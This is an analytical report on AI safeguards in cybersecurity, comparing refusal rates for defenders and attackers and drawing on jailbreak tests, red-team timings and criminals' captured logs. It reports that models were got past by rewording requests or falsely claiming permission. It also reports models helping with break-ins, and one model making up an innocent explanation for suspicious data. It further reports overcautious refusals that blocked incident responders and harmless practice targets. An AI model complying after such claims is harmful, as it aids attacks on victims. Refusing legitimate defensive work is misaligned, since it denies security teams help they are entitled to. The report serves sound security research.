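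The puzzles show a severe burden on penetration testers who use the newest models, but the asymmetry with attackers depends heavily on which model a tester's employer allows. A tester limited to Fable 5 through the API would have solved none of the puzzles, while an attacker could have downloaded DeepSeek v4 Flash and solved 86.4%. A tester allowed to use the older GPT-5.5, which rarely refused, could have solved more than the attacker. In Anthropic's apps, flagged requests to Fable 5 go to Opus 4.8, which solved 76.2%. The asymmetry could differ on harder attacks, where the best hosted models may have a larger lead over open-weight ones.

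Kassianik and colleagues reran GPT-5.6 Sol after their account passed the first level of OpenAI's verification, and it solved 87.2% of the puzzles, up from 9.4%. They caution that verification may not explain the whole change, since OpenAI could have altered the service between the two runs. Something else probably changed, because Sol's investigation score fell from 91.4% to 78.8%, and there is no obvious reason verifying a customer would make a model worse at reading logs.

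### Refusals of harmless targets

A model can refuse a lot of legitimate testing and still fail to stop attacks. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, asked agents built on eight models to find and exploit flaws in websites. Some targets were harmless practice pages that superficially resembled public sites. Others were realistic production sites in sectors such as healthcare and government, to which the researchers had added pages with the same kinds of flaw.

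Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every attempt on the practice pages and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 85%, but neither refused any on the realistic sites. Six of the eight models refused 5% or less of the attempts on realistic sites. GPT-5.2, the strictest, refused 62% of attempts on realistic sites and every attempt on the practice pages. Agents examined a realistic target, recognised what it was and then refused in only 18 of 800 attempts.

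Jones and colleagues blame models for judging a target by its description in the request instead of checking it. As a result, the two Claude models stopped helping a tester with a practice page but would have kept helping someone targeting a hospital's website, which is the outcome critics of safeguards complain about. The experiment predates the filters on Fable 5, which would probably block both requests.

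Defenders who can run an open-weight model may meet very few refusals even if they leave its safeguards in place. Zabihi and Pelaseyed looked for refusals in excerpts from 650 runs of unaltered DeepSeek and GLM models on authorised hacking tasks and found none, though the excerpts left out much of what the models wrote. They also compared the models with abliterated versions in four main tests. In the only one that showed a clear difference, abliterated GLM completed 36 of 120 tasks and the original completed 22. When outside companies ran versions of the two GLM models on the same tasks, the original completed 69 and the abliterated one 56. An attacker who uses an abliterated model may therefore gain little over a defender who uses the original.

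## Tests of how well safeguards stop attackers

Most of the requests in the refusal tests came from people who asked openly for help and accepted the answer they got. Attackers can try to get around a refusal, so the asymmetry claim also depends on how long that takes and how good the model's help is afterwards.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has measured how long it takes to get past their safeguards. Its staff, often working with the developer, pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, which works on a wide range of forbidden requests. They had found one in every system they tested, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). The table combines the report's figures with further comparisons that Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, gave that month in *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025).

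| Model attacked | Forbidden requests | Expert time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Another leading model, six months newer | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| One model, two kinds of request | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| Recent models from two providers | Biological misuse | About 30 minutes and about 5 hours |

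The rise from 10 minutes to seven hours is progress, but it concerns biology, where companies had built their strongest defences. The institute found safeguards on other subjects much easier to bypass, and models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak. Someone who wanted help with hacking in 2025 may therefore have needed only minutes to get it.

Davies attributes the improvement to companies' spending on safeguards, not to models becoming more intelligent. In a public competition the institute helped run, models' general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well they resisted attack. A very capable model can therefore have safeguards that are easy to bypass if its developer spends little on them.

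Differences between providers' safeguards help attackers, who can choose their provider and need only one capable model with weak safeguards. A security team may have to use whichever model its employer has approved. If the most careful developer makes its safeguards ten times harder to bypass, the attackers' easiest route may still be as easy as before.

Open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, according to the summary that accompanies Davies's talk, though Davies doesn't give that figure in the talk itself. If the comparison is with a closed model that takes five hours, an open-weight model would take about 20 minutes. A poorly protected hosted model takes a similar time, but its provider can still fix it.

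### Newer figures for hacking

Safeguards against hacking have since become harder to bypass, at least on OpenAI's models. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had selected, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports that it took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, apparently in the same test.

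Six hours is close to the time needed to get past the best biological safeguards in 2025. The comparison is loose, because the UK AI Security Institute tested different models and its methods have improved. In February 2026 the institute announced that it had automated the search for universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can do the same, hours of expert labour will become a less useful measure of a safeguard's strength.

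Six hours is very little for an organised group if it has someone with the institute's skills. It is less than the seven hours the earlier calculation allowed for a bypass.

The institute tested the next model more thoroughly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds in which the institute reported jailbreaks and OpenAI tried to fix them. The institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours, and expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

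Unlike a real attacker, these testers could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. A real attacker sees little more than a blocked request and has to guess why. An outsider would presumably have taken longer to find the same jailbreaks, but the test didn't measure how much longer.

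Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol provides the most direct comparison of defenders and attackers using the same model. It refused most of the hacking puzzles from Kassianik and colleagues, who did not try to bypass its safeguards. The institute's experts did bypass them, apparently without reducing the model's ability. On this model, a penetration tester who follows the rules was therefore at a very large disadvantage to an attacker as skilled and well informed as the institute's staff, though few criminals are likely to be that skilled and none should have the same information.

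OpenAI's monitors were still weaker on hacking than on biology, flagging 80.6% of hacking examples and 94.8% of biological ones in a test of deliberately difficult high-risk activity. The test included borderline cases, so the monitors may do better on ordinary attacks. Borderline cases are common in security work, which may be part of why hacking is harder to police. The institute suggests that a subject with fewer harmless uses is easier to safeguard without obstructing legitimate users.

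### Success when the attacker persists

In *Proprietary Problems*, Cisco researchers Conley and Chang (2026) measured how often attacks succeed against 15 closed models. Their results are useful for comparing models that the institute does not name. They tested the models with 30,090 single prompts and with 6,986 attacks, spread over 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could respond to a refusal and try again. The table gives the results for nine of the 15 models.

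| Model | Success with a single prompt | Success when the attacker persisted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

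GPT-5.4 looks almost as safe as Claude Opus 4.5 against a single prompt, but persistent attackers succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, halved the success rate of persistent attacks, but an attacker can usually choose whether that mode is on.

The falls of 26 to 35 percentage points in the Amazon results are odd, because a persistent attacker can always begin with the prompt that would have worked by itself. They suggest that the two tests contained different requests or counted success differently, so some of the rises for other models may also have little to do with persistence. The rates for persistent attacks could also be too low, because Conley and Chang counted each attack separately, at nearly five per conversation, and someone who tried all five would succeed more often than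 someone who tried one.

The absolute figures are a poor guide to how much help hackers can get. Conley and Chang tested models without the filters companies add to their products, and they deliberately included prompts that tend to succeed. Many of the prompts were about subjects such as hate speech, profanity and professional advice. Cisco also sells security products, so it benefits if customers think a model's own safeguards are inadequate. The differences between models are more informative, and support Davies's finding that some providers are far easier targets than others.

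### Long attacks and repeated attempts

When OpenAI designs safeguards, it concentrates on universal jailbreaks because useful help with a break-in usually takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model. If an attacker needed a new jailbreak for each exchange, the effort required would rise rapidly.

The costs may not rise that fast if the attacker can retry a refused step. Suppose a break-in takes 50 steps and the safeguards have a 10% chance of refusing each one. If a single refusal ended the attempt, the attacker would have about a one in 200 chance (0.9^50) of finishing. If the attacker could retry refused steps, with the same chance of refusal each time, the whole break-in would take five or six extra tries on average.

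Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5 with automated attacks that lasted up to 400 turns and could go back to an earlier point whenever the safeguards blocked them, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. The attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and some involved only encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic had not yet seen a jailbreak succeed on more complex and realistic tasks.

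An attacker who can't get past Fable 5's safeguards can therefore switch to Opus 4.8, whose safeguards failed in more than half of these attacks. Opus 4.8 is much worse at writing exploits than Fable 5's underlying model. Fable 5's stronger safeguards mainly keep attackers from using that extra ability, and do much less to keep them from getting help with work that Opus 4.8 can already do.

Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for weaknesses. They made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and found two jailbreaks that worked on particular tasks, but no universal one. This is better evidence about ordinary attackers than the institute's tests, because these testers had no inside access. But it is hard to know how much serious effort those hours represent. Attempts took an average of 36 seconds, so many must have been automated or casual.

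Outsiders and a company can also disagree about whether its safeguards have been broken. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers a hacker who claimed to have bypassed the model shortly after its launch. Anthropic denied that this was a real jailbreak, and has since acknowledged that there is no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is. One jailbreak might produce a single mildly improper answer while another opens up most of what a model can do, and news reports may call both a bypass. The claim that every model gets jailbroken is therefore much less informative than the institute's narrower finding about universal jailbreaks.

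OpenAI has since strengthened the refusals that it trains into its models. In the company's own tests of jailbreaks for hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't include any additional requests that the separate filters would block. However, OpenAI chose the attacks, and a determined attacker will look for one that it hasn't thought of.

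OpenAI tested whether Astra's filters worked equally well in two of its products. The filters blocked 92% of requests for exploit development and red teaming in both. They blocked 85% of high-risk hacking activity in one product and 87.5% in the other. OpenAI intends to keep both kinds of help from ordinary users, but the filters stopped at least as much of what a professional red team does as of the activity that OpenAI considers most dangerous.

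### Quality of the help after a bypass

The institute's 2025 report found little sign that jailbreaks hinder attackers by making a model's answers worse. Universal jailbreaks produced forbidden answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The institute's comparison of attack times is less informative about answer quality, because it measured whether the model complied, not whether the answer was correct or usable by a novice.

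OpenAI measured the loss directly for GPT-5.6 Sol. It used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a test in which models reproduce known flaws in real software.

| GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, safeguards not blocking | 83.6% |
| Best automated jailbreak, safeguards not blocking | 83.0% |
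| Same jailbreak, safeguards blocking | 10.0% |
| Same jailbreak, after OpenAI's fixes | 0% |

The jailbreak itself barely reduced the model's ability, but the filters interrupted so many tasks that the attacker could complete only about one in eight of those the model could otherwise solve. In the earlier calculation, attackers became worse off than defenders once their model failed on just under 10% of tasks. The model of an attacker using this jailbreak would have failed on far more than that, even before OpenAI fixed the jailbreak.

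The institute's jailbreaks for the same model, which took experts with inside information a few hours to develop, achieved more than OpenAI's enormous automated search. They worked throughout long tasks such as finding flaws and developing exploits, and they did not seem to lower the model's scores on public tests of offensive skill. The last row of the table is also weaker evidence than it looks, since it shows that OpenAI could stop an attack it had already studied.

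Abliterated models, which are open-weight models with their refusals removed, avoid the filters altogether. People can cheaply abliterate even models with around a trillion parameters. The effect on ability was inconsistent in the tests by Zabihi and Pelaseyed. The abliterated GLM model beat the original in one comparison but did worse when outside companies ran the two versions. The worse result may mean that removing refusals slightly damaged the model, or that the companies ran the two versions differently. Neither result suggests that abliteration ruins a model. The main drawback for attackers is that they must start from an open-weight model, which may be weaker than the best hosted ones.

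### Experts, novices and account bans

The institute's times come from specialists who attack models for a living, and it expects a novice would take far longer to develop an attack like the seven-hour one. Many would-be attackers would never find a universal jailbreak themselves and would have to get one from somebody else. The tests don't measure how easily they could do that, what they would pay or how long the jailbreak would keep working.

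The tests also leave out account bans, which limit how often an attacker can retry. In the example of a 50-step break-in, an attacker who could retry freely needed only five or six extra tries. If the provider closed an account at its third refusal, about nine in ten break-in attempts would end before completion, even with the same filters.

An attacker could then open or steal another account, but would lose some time and perhaps the context of the work. The same rule could also close the account of a legitimate penetration tester, who can't replace it with a stolen one.

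## What attackers' own records show

Laboratory tests measure what specialists can do to a model, but researchers need criminals' own conversations with AI models to learn how much refusals hinder ordinary criminals. Several attackers have left such conversations where others could find them, and AI companies publish accounts of the misuse they detect on their services.

### A thousand sessions from one attacker

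The most detailed records come from an attacker who broke into a server and ran AI agents on it to attack other targets. The server's owner copied the attacker's files before cleaning the machine, then gave them to OALABS, a group of malware researchers. Its report, *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, describes more than 1,000 sessions with the coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, and evidence of break-ins at 14 or more companies. The logs contained the attacker's prompts, the tools the agents used, the models' written reasoning and any requests that a safeguard had blocked.

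Claude did almost all of the hacking. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), the unskilled attacker often gave Claude only vague orders such as "recon this", and Claude found exposed services, identified their flaws, wrote the exploits and collected the data. He also carelessly asked Claude to improve his résumé, which gave his full name, location and education history.

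Those sessions contained ten blocks for policy violations, nine from Claude Opus 4.5 and one from GPT-5.2-Codex. The attacker presented his work as authorised testing throughout. He got past most of the blocks by rewording the request, so he didn't need a seven-hour search for a bypass. If each rewording took ten minutes, the time allowed for a defender's refusal in the earlier calculation, the ten blocks would have delayed him by an hour and 40 minutes.

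Most of the blocks also came too late to help his victims. Help Net Security reports that the models mostly refused when he asked how to make money from data he had already stolen, since a genuine tester would have no reason to ask that. He eventually got a list of strategies that included extortion and selling access to other criminals. Claude also ranked the victims by how much their data might be worth, in a report titled "Goldmine". The logs don't show whether he made any money.

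Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning suggested that safeguards should do most to stop people like this attacker, who needed a model's help. But he needed only a false statement and some patience, not technical skill, to get past Opus 4.5's refusals.

The investigators at OALABS Research also had trouble with safeguards, running into "multiple Claude policy violations" while using Claude to build a tool for reading the logs. Their small defensive project met several blocks, while a long criminal campaign met ten. The contrast is striking but hard to interpret, because the researchers don't give the number of blocks or the version of Claude they used, and a newer version might have had stricter filters. Their work also involved text from real attacks, which could have triggered a filter even if their own requests were harmless.

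One of the researchers, a professional reverse engineer, argues against making models refuse more. He thinks an attacker could probably repeat the whole campaign with a less restricted model such as Kimi. This is plausible, since the attacker relied on flaws that were already public and on models at least a generation old. But OALABS didn't test it, so the logs don't show how many of the 14 companies the attacker would have got into with a weaker model.

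### Wider evidence from exposed logs

The August 2026 study by Cisco Talos covers many more attackers. Its researchers found the attackers' prompt logs on machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The researchers conclude that safeguards gave little protection. Most attackers got help after simply claiming that they had permission or owned the target, and none needed sophisticated techniques. They don't report how often models refused overall, and the individual cases are more mixed than their conclusion suggests.

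In one case, an operator planned to email people in a database of tens of millions of records to find out which addresses still worked. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up to the service named in the messages, and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The operator replied that the recipients were former users. The model accepted this without evidence and withdrew its objection. It also made up an innocent explanation for file names that suggested the addresses came from other companies.

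Another operator wanted software for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network with traffic until it stops working. He knew little about programming and said he was testing his own home network. The model built the basic software after a few questions. It began to object when he revealed that nearly 2,000 Android televisions were connecting to the software, and continued to object when he insisted they were his own virtual machines. He already had a working tool by then, but every later repair required a long argument with the model.

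A third attacker, who spoke Spanish, looked for flaws in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The model he was using refused, and he spent a lot of time trying to persuade it. He then switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. His agent copied one app's database, including records of more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallets.

Of the cases in the study, this last one best supports the asymmetry claim. The refusals delayed the attacker only until he changed models, and the replacement was good enough for the job. But the job was fairly easy, because some of the apps still contained a developer mode that let anyone skip the login. A model that can find such a flaw may be of little use against a well-defended bank.

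Attackers' own lack of skill seems to have limited them more than refusals did. Cisco Talos found that novices often ended up with malware that technically worked but couldn't improve or repair it. Skilled attackers built much more effective systems. One group's toolkit ran campaigns over several months without human help and compromised targets mainly in Southeast Asia. The researchers found little or no sign that any model had refused to take part in those campaigns.

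### True and false claims of permission

These attackers did well by falsely claiming permission, yet the students in the defence competition, who had permission, got more refusals when they said so. Together, the results seem to suggest that models are more likely to accept false claims of permission than true ones.

The two results compare different things, so they don't really conflict. In the competition, the questions that mentioned permission were probably the more dangerous-sounding ones. The attacker in the OALABS case claimed permission all the time, so his logs can't show how often Opus 4.5 would have refused him without that claim. It might have refused very little, since the same model didn't refuse any attempt when Jones and colleagues asked it to attack realistic websites.

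The logs that Cisco Talos collected are better evidence on this point, because some of them show a model objecting and then complying after the user made a claim. This happened with the bulk emails and with a user who said he was working for a bug bounty, a scheme in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws in its software. Sometimes repeating the words "bug bounty" was enough to get the model to continue.

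Claims of permission failed in other conversations. Models often asked apparent novices for proof, such as a link to a bug bounty's rules or a written agreement. They were also sometimes inconsistent with the same person. A model refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation for a Portuguese-speaking user who may have been a security consultant. In the same user's other sessions, a remark such as "my own server" was enough for the model to start guessing passwords.

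A claim of permission seems to work best when the rest of the conversation fits it. Professional testers look for flaws and write exploits, so an intruder who asks for help with the same tasks is hard to tell apart from them. Testers don't usually control thousands of strangers' televisions or need to know what stolen data would sell for, so requests like these make the claim less plausible. If this explanation is right, a model that judges requests by their plausibility may interfere with extortion but will fail to stop much of the break-in that comes before it.

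Trusting these claims also helps defenders. Cisco Talos describes a bug hunter whose instructions to the model listed the systems he could and couldn't test and the payment for each kind of flaw. The model cooperated readily and helped him document more than 40 findings. The researchers thought he was legitimate, but they often couldn't tell whether a user had a real client. Any estimate from such logs of how often models refuse attackers would depend on similar guesses about which users were attackers.

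The success of false claims therefore supports the asymmetry claim less than it first appears to. It shows that safeguards failed to stop attackers, but an authorised penetration tester could have said the same thing truthfully and presumably got the same help. On Opus 4.5, the attacker's lie gave him no obvious advantage over an honest tester. Fable 5's stricter filters stop both from getting help this way, which burdens the honest tester more if the attacker can get help elsewhere.

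### Comparing the refusal rates

Safeguards blocked the attacker ten times in more than 1,000 sessions, so they interrupted at most about 1% of the sessions. The models in the competition study refused 12.2% of the students' questions. The two figures differ in almost every respect, so they do not show that defenders meet refusals 12 times as often as attackers.

| | Attacker's logs | Student competition |
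|---|---|---|
| Rate | At most about 1% | 12.2% |
| Unit | Agent session | Single question and answer |
| What counts | Recorded policy violation | Answer containing a phrase typical of refusals |
| Models | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2-Codex | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B |
| People | One attacker | Students defending live systems |
| Claims of permission | Throughout | In about 6% of questions |

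The difference in units makes the gap look smaller than it is, because a session can contain many requests, each of which could trigger a refusal. If the attacker made ten requests per session, his ten blocks would come to about 0.1% of his requests. If a student asked ten questions and each had a 12.2% chance of refusal, the chance of at least one refusal would be 73% (1 − 0.878^10). The attacker's sessions could have been much longer or shorter than this. In the logs that Cisco Talos studied, one operator's agent carried out more than 4,200 actions in two sessions.

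The definitions have the opposite effect. The competition researchers counted vague and evasive answers as refusals, but the attacker's total counts only recorded policy violations, and a model can decline a request in ordinary words without creating such a record. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* says that Codex turned down several of the attacker's requests, including one to scan a live target without authorisation and one to reveal a secret key, but recorded only one violation. The attacker's rate per session would reach 12.2% only if the records were missing about 11 of every 12 refusals, which seems a lot, but the published accounts don't rule it out.

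Some of the sessions may not have been attacks. The attacker had copied his Claude installation from a software developer, and it still contained the developer's old sessions. OALABS Research refers to "more than 1,000 attacker sessions" but uses the same figure for everything it collected, so it may have counted the developer's sessions too. The attacker's work on his résumé wouldn't have triggered a cyber safeguard either. Removing harmless sessions would raise his refusal rate.

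The models are also from different periods. A better comparison for Opus 4.5 is the slightly newer Opus 4.8. Kassianik and colleagues tested it on complete tasks, which resemble agent sessions more closely than single questions do. It refused 4.3% of attempts at hacking puzzles and 2.2% of defensive investigations. At these rates, defenders still met more refusals than the attacker, but the gap was a few percentage points instead of 11. The rates are based on only seven refusals, too few for a precise estimate.

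The choice of attacker matters even more than the choice of model. The OALABS case became public because the attacker kept breaking into companies and left his files on someone else's server, so it can't represent people who gave up after a refusal.

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's report on operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes another attacker, an Iranian who used free Claude accounts to develop spyware. Claude refused about 90% of his openly malicious requests, roughly the same share as Fable 5.1's underlying model refused in Anthropic's tests. It was less consistent in refusing requests that looked harmless by themselves, and he still ended up with software that recorded keystrokes, took screenshots and stole passwords. A high refusal rate for openly malicious requests is therefore a poor measure of whether an attacker gets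 what he wants.

### Stolen accounts and keys

The attacker used a Claude installation stolen from a developer who had been working on websites and other harmless projects. An intruder compromised the developer's server on 2 February 2026, and two weeks later the whole installation appeared on a machine the attacker controlled. The logs suggest that the developer and the attacker were both using the installation. Help Net Security reports that the attacker's files contained other stolen Claude installations, so he probably did this routinely.

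Stolen access saves the attacker the price of a subscription, makes him harder for the provider to identify, and makes bans much less effective. If Anthropic had closed an account after every third policy violation, the nine violations from Claude would have led to three closures over the whole campaign. Each closure would have taken an account from a developer who had done nothing wrong, and an attacker with enough spare installations could have continued.

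Other attackers steal API keys, the strings of characters that let a program use a customer's account. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who attacked European political organisations for a month using only stolen keys, and got inside at least 14 of his 42 targets. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Even if a provider eventually notices such activity, attackers can do a lot in a few weeks. In one of the group's break-ins, attackers went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

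Anthropic says the attackers took these keys from its customers and never got into Anthropic's own systems. Some customers had accidentally published their keys in apps, websites or public code. Attackers run programs that search for such keys continuously, so finding them can take little work once the program is written. The laboratory tests measured how long experts took to bypass a model's safeguards, and those times don't include obtaining stolen keys because the testers had no need to hide who they were.

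Buying access from other criminals is riskier. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group offered cheap access to Claude, but secretly connected its customers to a different model and stole their login details. Criminals who pay for a strong model may therefore get a weaker one and lose their own accounts. This case is a counterexample to the usual assumption behind the asymmetry claim that these markets are cheap and reliable, although some of them may be.

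A stolen key also gives an attacker access only to the models its owner can use. Anthropic describes a criminal group that attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that had not yet been released. The group tried more than a dozen approaches and failed each time, although it stole ordinary keys from at least one company. Anthropic has an interest in reporting that its most restricted models stayed secure, and one group's failure doesn't show that others will fail. But the case suggests that access to a widely sold model is much easier to steal than access to one that only a few organisations hold.

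### Life after a ban

Bans might still burden attackers if replacing an account took long enough. Anthropic says it banned the accounts in its case studies, but it rarely reports what the hackers in those studies did next. Its clearest example of what happened after a ban concerns biology. In May 2026 it banned the operator of a service that gave virologists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The operator was back within days, and later changed the service so that more permissive models received the prompts Claude would refuse.

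A large organisation can have replacements ready for accounts that get banned. Anthropic accuses people affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved to a second group. Few criminals could afford that many accounts, but a hacker may need only one or two.

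Anthropic doesn't report any state-backed group responding to a ban by moving to models on its own machines, where no provider can see what it does. The nearest case is a consultant who used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The finished system used local models, so the ban ended Claude's help with the design but didn't stop the surveillance. A military researcher in China also ran a model on an internal network while he was using Claude. Both had local models before Anthropic banned them, so neither case shows that bans drive state groups to self-hosting.

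There is better evidence that strong safeguards push people towards other hosted models. Z.ai, the maker of the GLM models, tried to distil Fable's hacking skills. According to Anthropic, the safeguards spoiled the results so badly that Z.ai gave up. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. This fits Davies's finding that protection varies greatly between providers. Fable's safeguards hindered Z.ai, but how much depended on how good the other company's model was.

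Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos models in the roughly nine months that the report covers, and credits their safeguards. The safeguards may be the reason, but there was also little opportunity for such misuse, because Fable 5 was public for only about nine weeks of that period and Mythos went only to selected partners. Anthropic can also count only the misuse it detects. It says the cases it published are not "typical misuse", so they can't be used to estimate how common hacking was on the older models.

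### Attackers who stay on monitored models

Many of the attackers in these records kept using hosted American models, including some who could easily have switched to models that nobody monitors. The asymmetry claim, in its simplest form, assumes that attackers will make that switch. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation that used Claude for everything from choosing targets to sorting stolen data. Its activity matched public reports about the well-known Russian hacking group Midnight Blizzard. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code that year in attacks on about 30 organisations. State-backed groups can afford to run large open-weight models, and they have good reason to keep their work secret.

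They gave up much of that secrecy by using Claude. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the Russian operation had targeted. It also learned that two members of a Chinese hacking group were undergraduates, and that one of them had been interviewing for a job at a security company. Anthropic sometimes passes such information to governments and other companies. These groups must have either thought Claude was worth the exposure or underestimated how much Anthropic could see.

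Attackers may favor hosted models partly because they can steal access to them. A stolen key is free and saves a criminal from buying or renting processors, so he might choose Claude even if an open-weight model were almost as good. The attackers' choices suggest that hosted models had some advantage, but they can't show how much of it came from better capabilities.

These records also can't show what proportion of attackers use hosted models. Anthropic sees only people who use Claude. The hackers in the Talos study used mostly closed models, as Axios reported, but the researchers studied logs from programs that people usually run with hosted models. An attacker who ran an open-weight model privately and kept the files secure would appear in neither source.

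Some criminals want to avoid monitoring. Check Point Research (2026) found forum users recommending self-hosted open-weight models for that purpose and sharing lists of AI assistants without restrictions or monitoring. The posts don't show how many readers followed the advice or how well the models worked for them. But if cautious attackers leave monitored services, the attackers whom providers catch and whose logs researchers recover will tend to be the careless ones.

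## What security teams report, and the Hugging Face breach

Defenders can complain publicly when a safeguard hinders their work, and many did in 2026. Hugging Face gave one of the fullest accounts, after hosted models refused its responders' requests during an investigation.

### What the responders had to do

AI agents carried out roughly 17,600 actions in the attack on Hugging Face between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published two weeks later, reconstructs the attack step by step. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the Italian technology company noze, the agents took 7,677 of those actions on 11 July alone, an average of more than five a minute. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions failed, but the responders couldn't tell which ones mattered without examining them.

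Someone who spent one minute on each action would need 293 hours. Ten people sharing the work would need almost four working days, which fits Hugging Face's estimate that this kind of analysis usually takes days.

The agents had also encoded much of what they sent. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the responders found once they had reproduced the encoding. An intruder might still be able to use any password or key the responders missed, although Hugging Face had begun replacing its credentials more widely as a precaution.

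To do this work with AI, the responders had to give a model the attacker's own commands and malicious code. Hugging Face said the providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It didn't name the models at first, but according to noze, the later report named Claude Opus and Fable and complained that their safeguards treated taking apart an exploit the same as launching one.

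Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) describes the blocked tasks as malware analysis and incident response. Anthropic lists both among the benign uses that Fable 5's classifiers should allow, so by its own standard the blocks on Fable were probably errors. But Anthropic had knowingly accepted this kind of error when it set the classifiers to trigger on some harmless requests.

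Hugging Face also needed help at a bad time. Fable 5 had returned on 1 July with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that it blocked the jailbreak behind the US export controls "in over 99% of cases". Anthropic had acknowledged that the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often. The responders encountered it less than two weeks after its release, before Anthropic released Opus 5 with looser filters, so they may have had a worse experience than they would have had a few months later. But the new classifier can't fully explain the refusals, because Opus blocked the responders too.

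In Kassianik and colleagues' tests, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 rarely refused to investigate old incidents, so one would have expected Hugging Face's responders to have far less trouble. But the test investigations mostly required a model to search security logs, while Hugging Face's responders needed one to decode malicious code and explain what it did. If the filters respond more to the material than to the task, an average refusal rate for incident response will be misleading. Refusals may be rare until the responder reaches the attacker's tools, which are often the most important evidence.

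### Time lost to the refusals

Neither Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July nor noze's detailed summary of the later report gives a figure for the time responders lost to refusals or mentions whether the company had applied for vetted access. The company's comparison of hours with days describes the time AI analysis saved in general, so it can't be used to measure the time lost to refusals.

The dates set an upper limit on the delay the refusals caused. noze puts the agents' last action at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after Hugging Face had cut their network access. On Thursday, Hugging Face announced that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week" and reconstructed the timeline. The detection, the refusals, the switch to GLM-5.2 and the first analysis must have happened within three or four days. The refusals probably delayed the work by much less than that, perhaps only hours, because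 the responders still had time to set up the other model and finish.

Hugging Face's experience with open-weight models made the switch easier. The company used a quantised version of GLM-5.2, which needs less memory because it stores the model's numbers less precisely.

The refusals probably didn't prolong the break-in itself. Hugging Face ran into them when it began to analyse the logs. According to noze, detection was slow because nobody connected the warnings from several of the company's monitoring systems or raised their priority while the attack was under way. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

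Vetted access might have prevented some of the refusals, but only if Hugging Face had obtained it beforehand. Anthropic took a few days to approve Helton's application, about as long as Hugging Face took to disclose the breach publicly after detecting it.

The company also ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines for a reason unrelated to refusals, which was to keep the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems. Some security teams would make the same choice even if Claude answered every question, so safeguards don't account for the full cost of running a model privately.

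### An attacker with its safeguards switched off

While the responders worked, they didn't know who had attacked them. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face cut the agents off, and told Hugging Face the next day.

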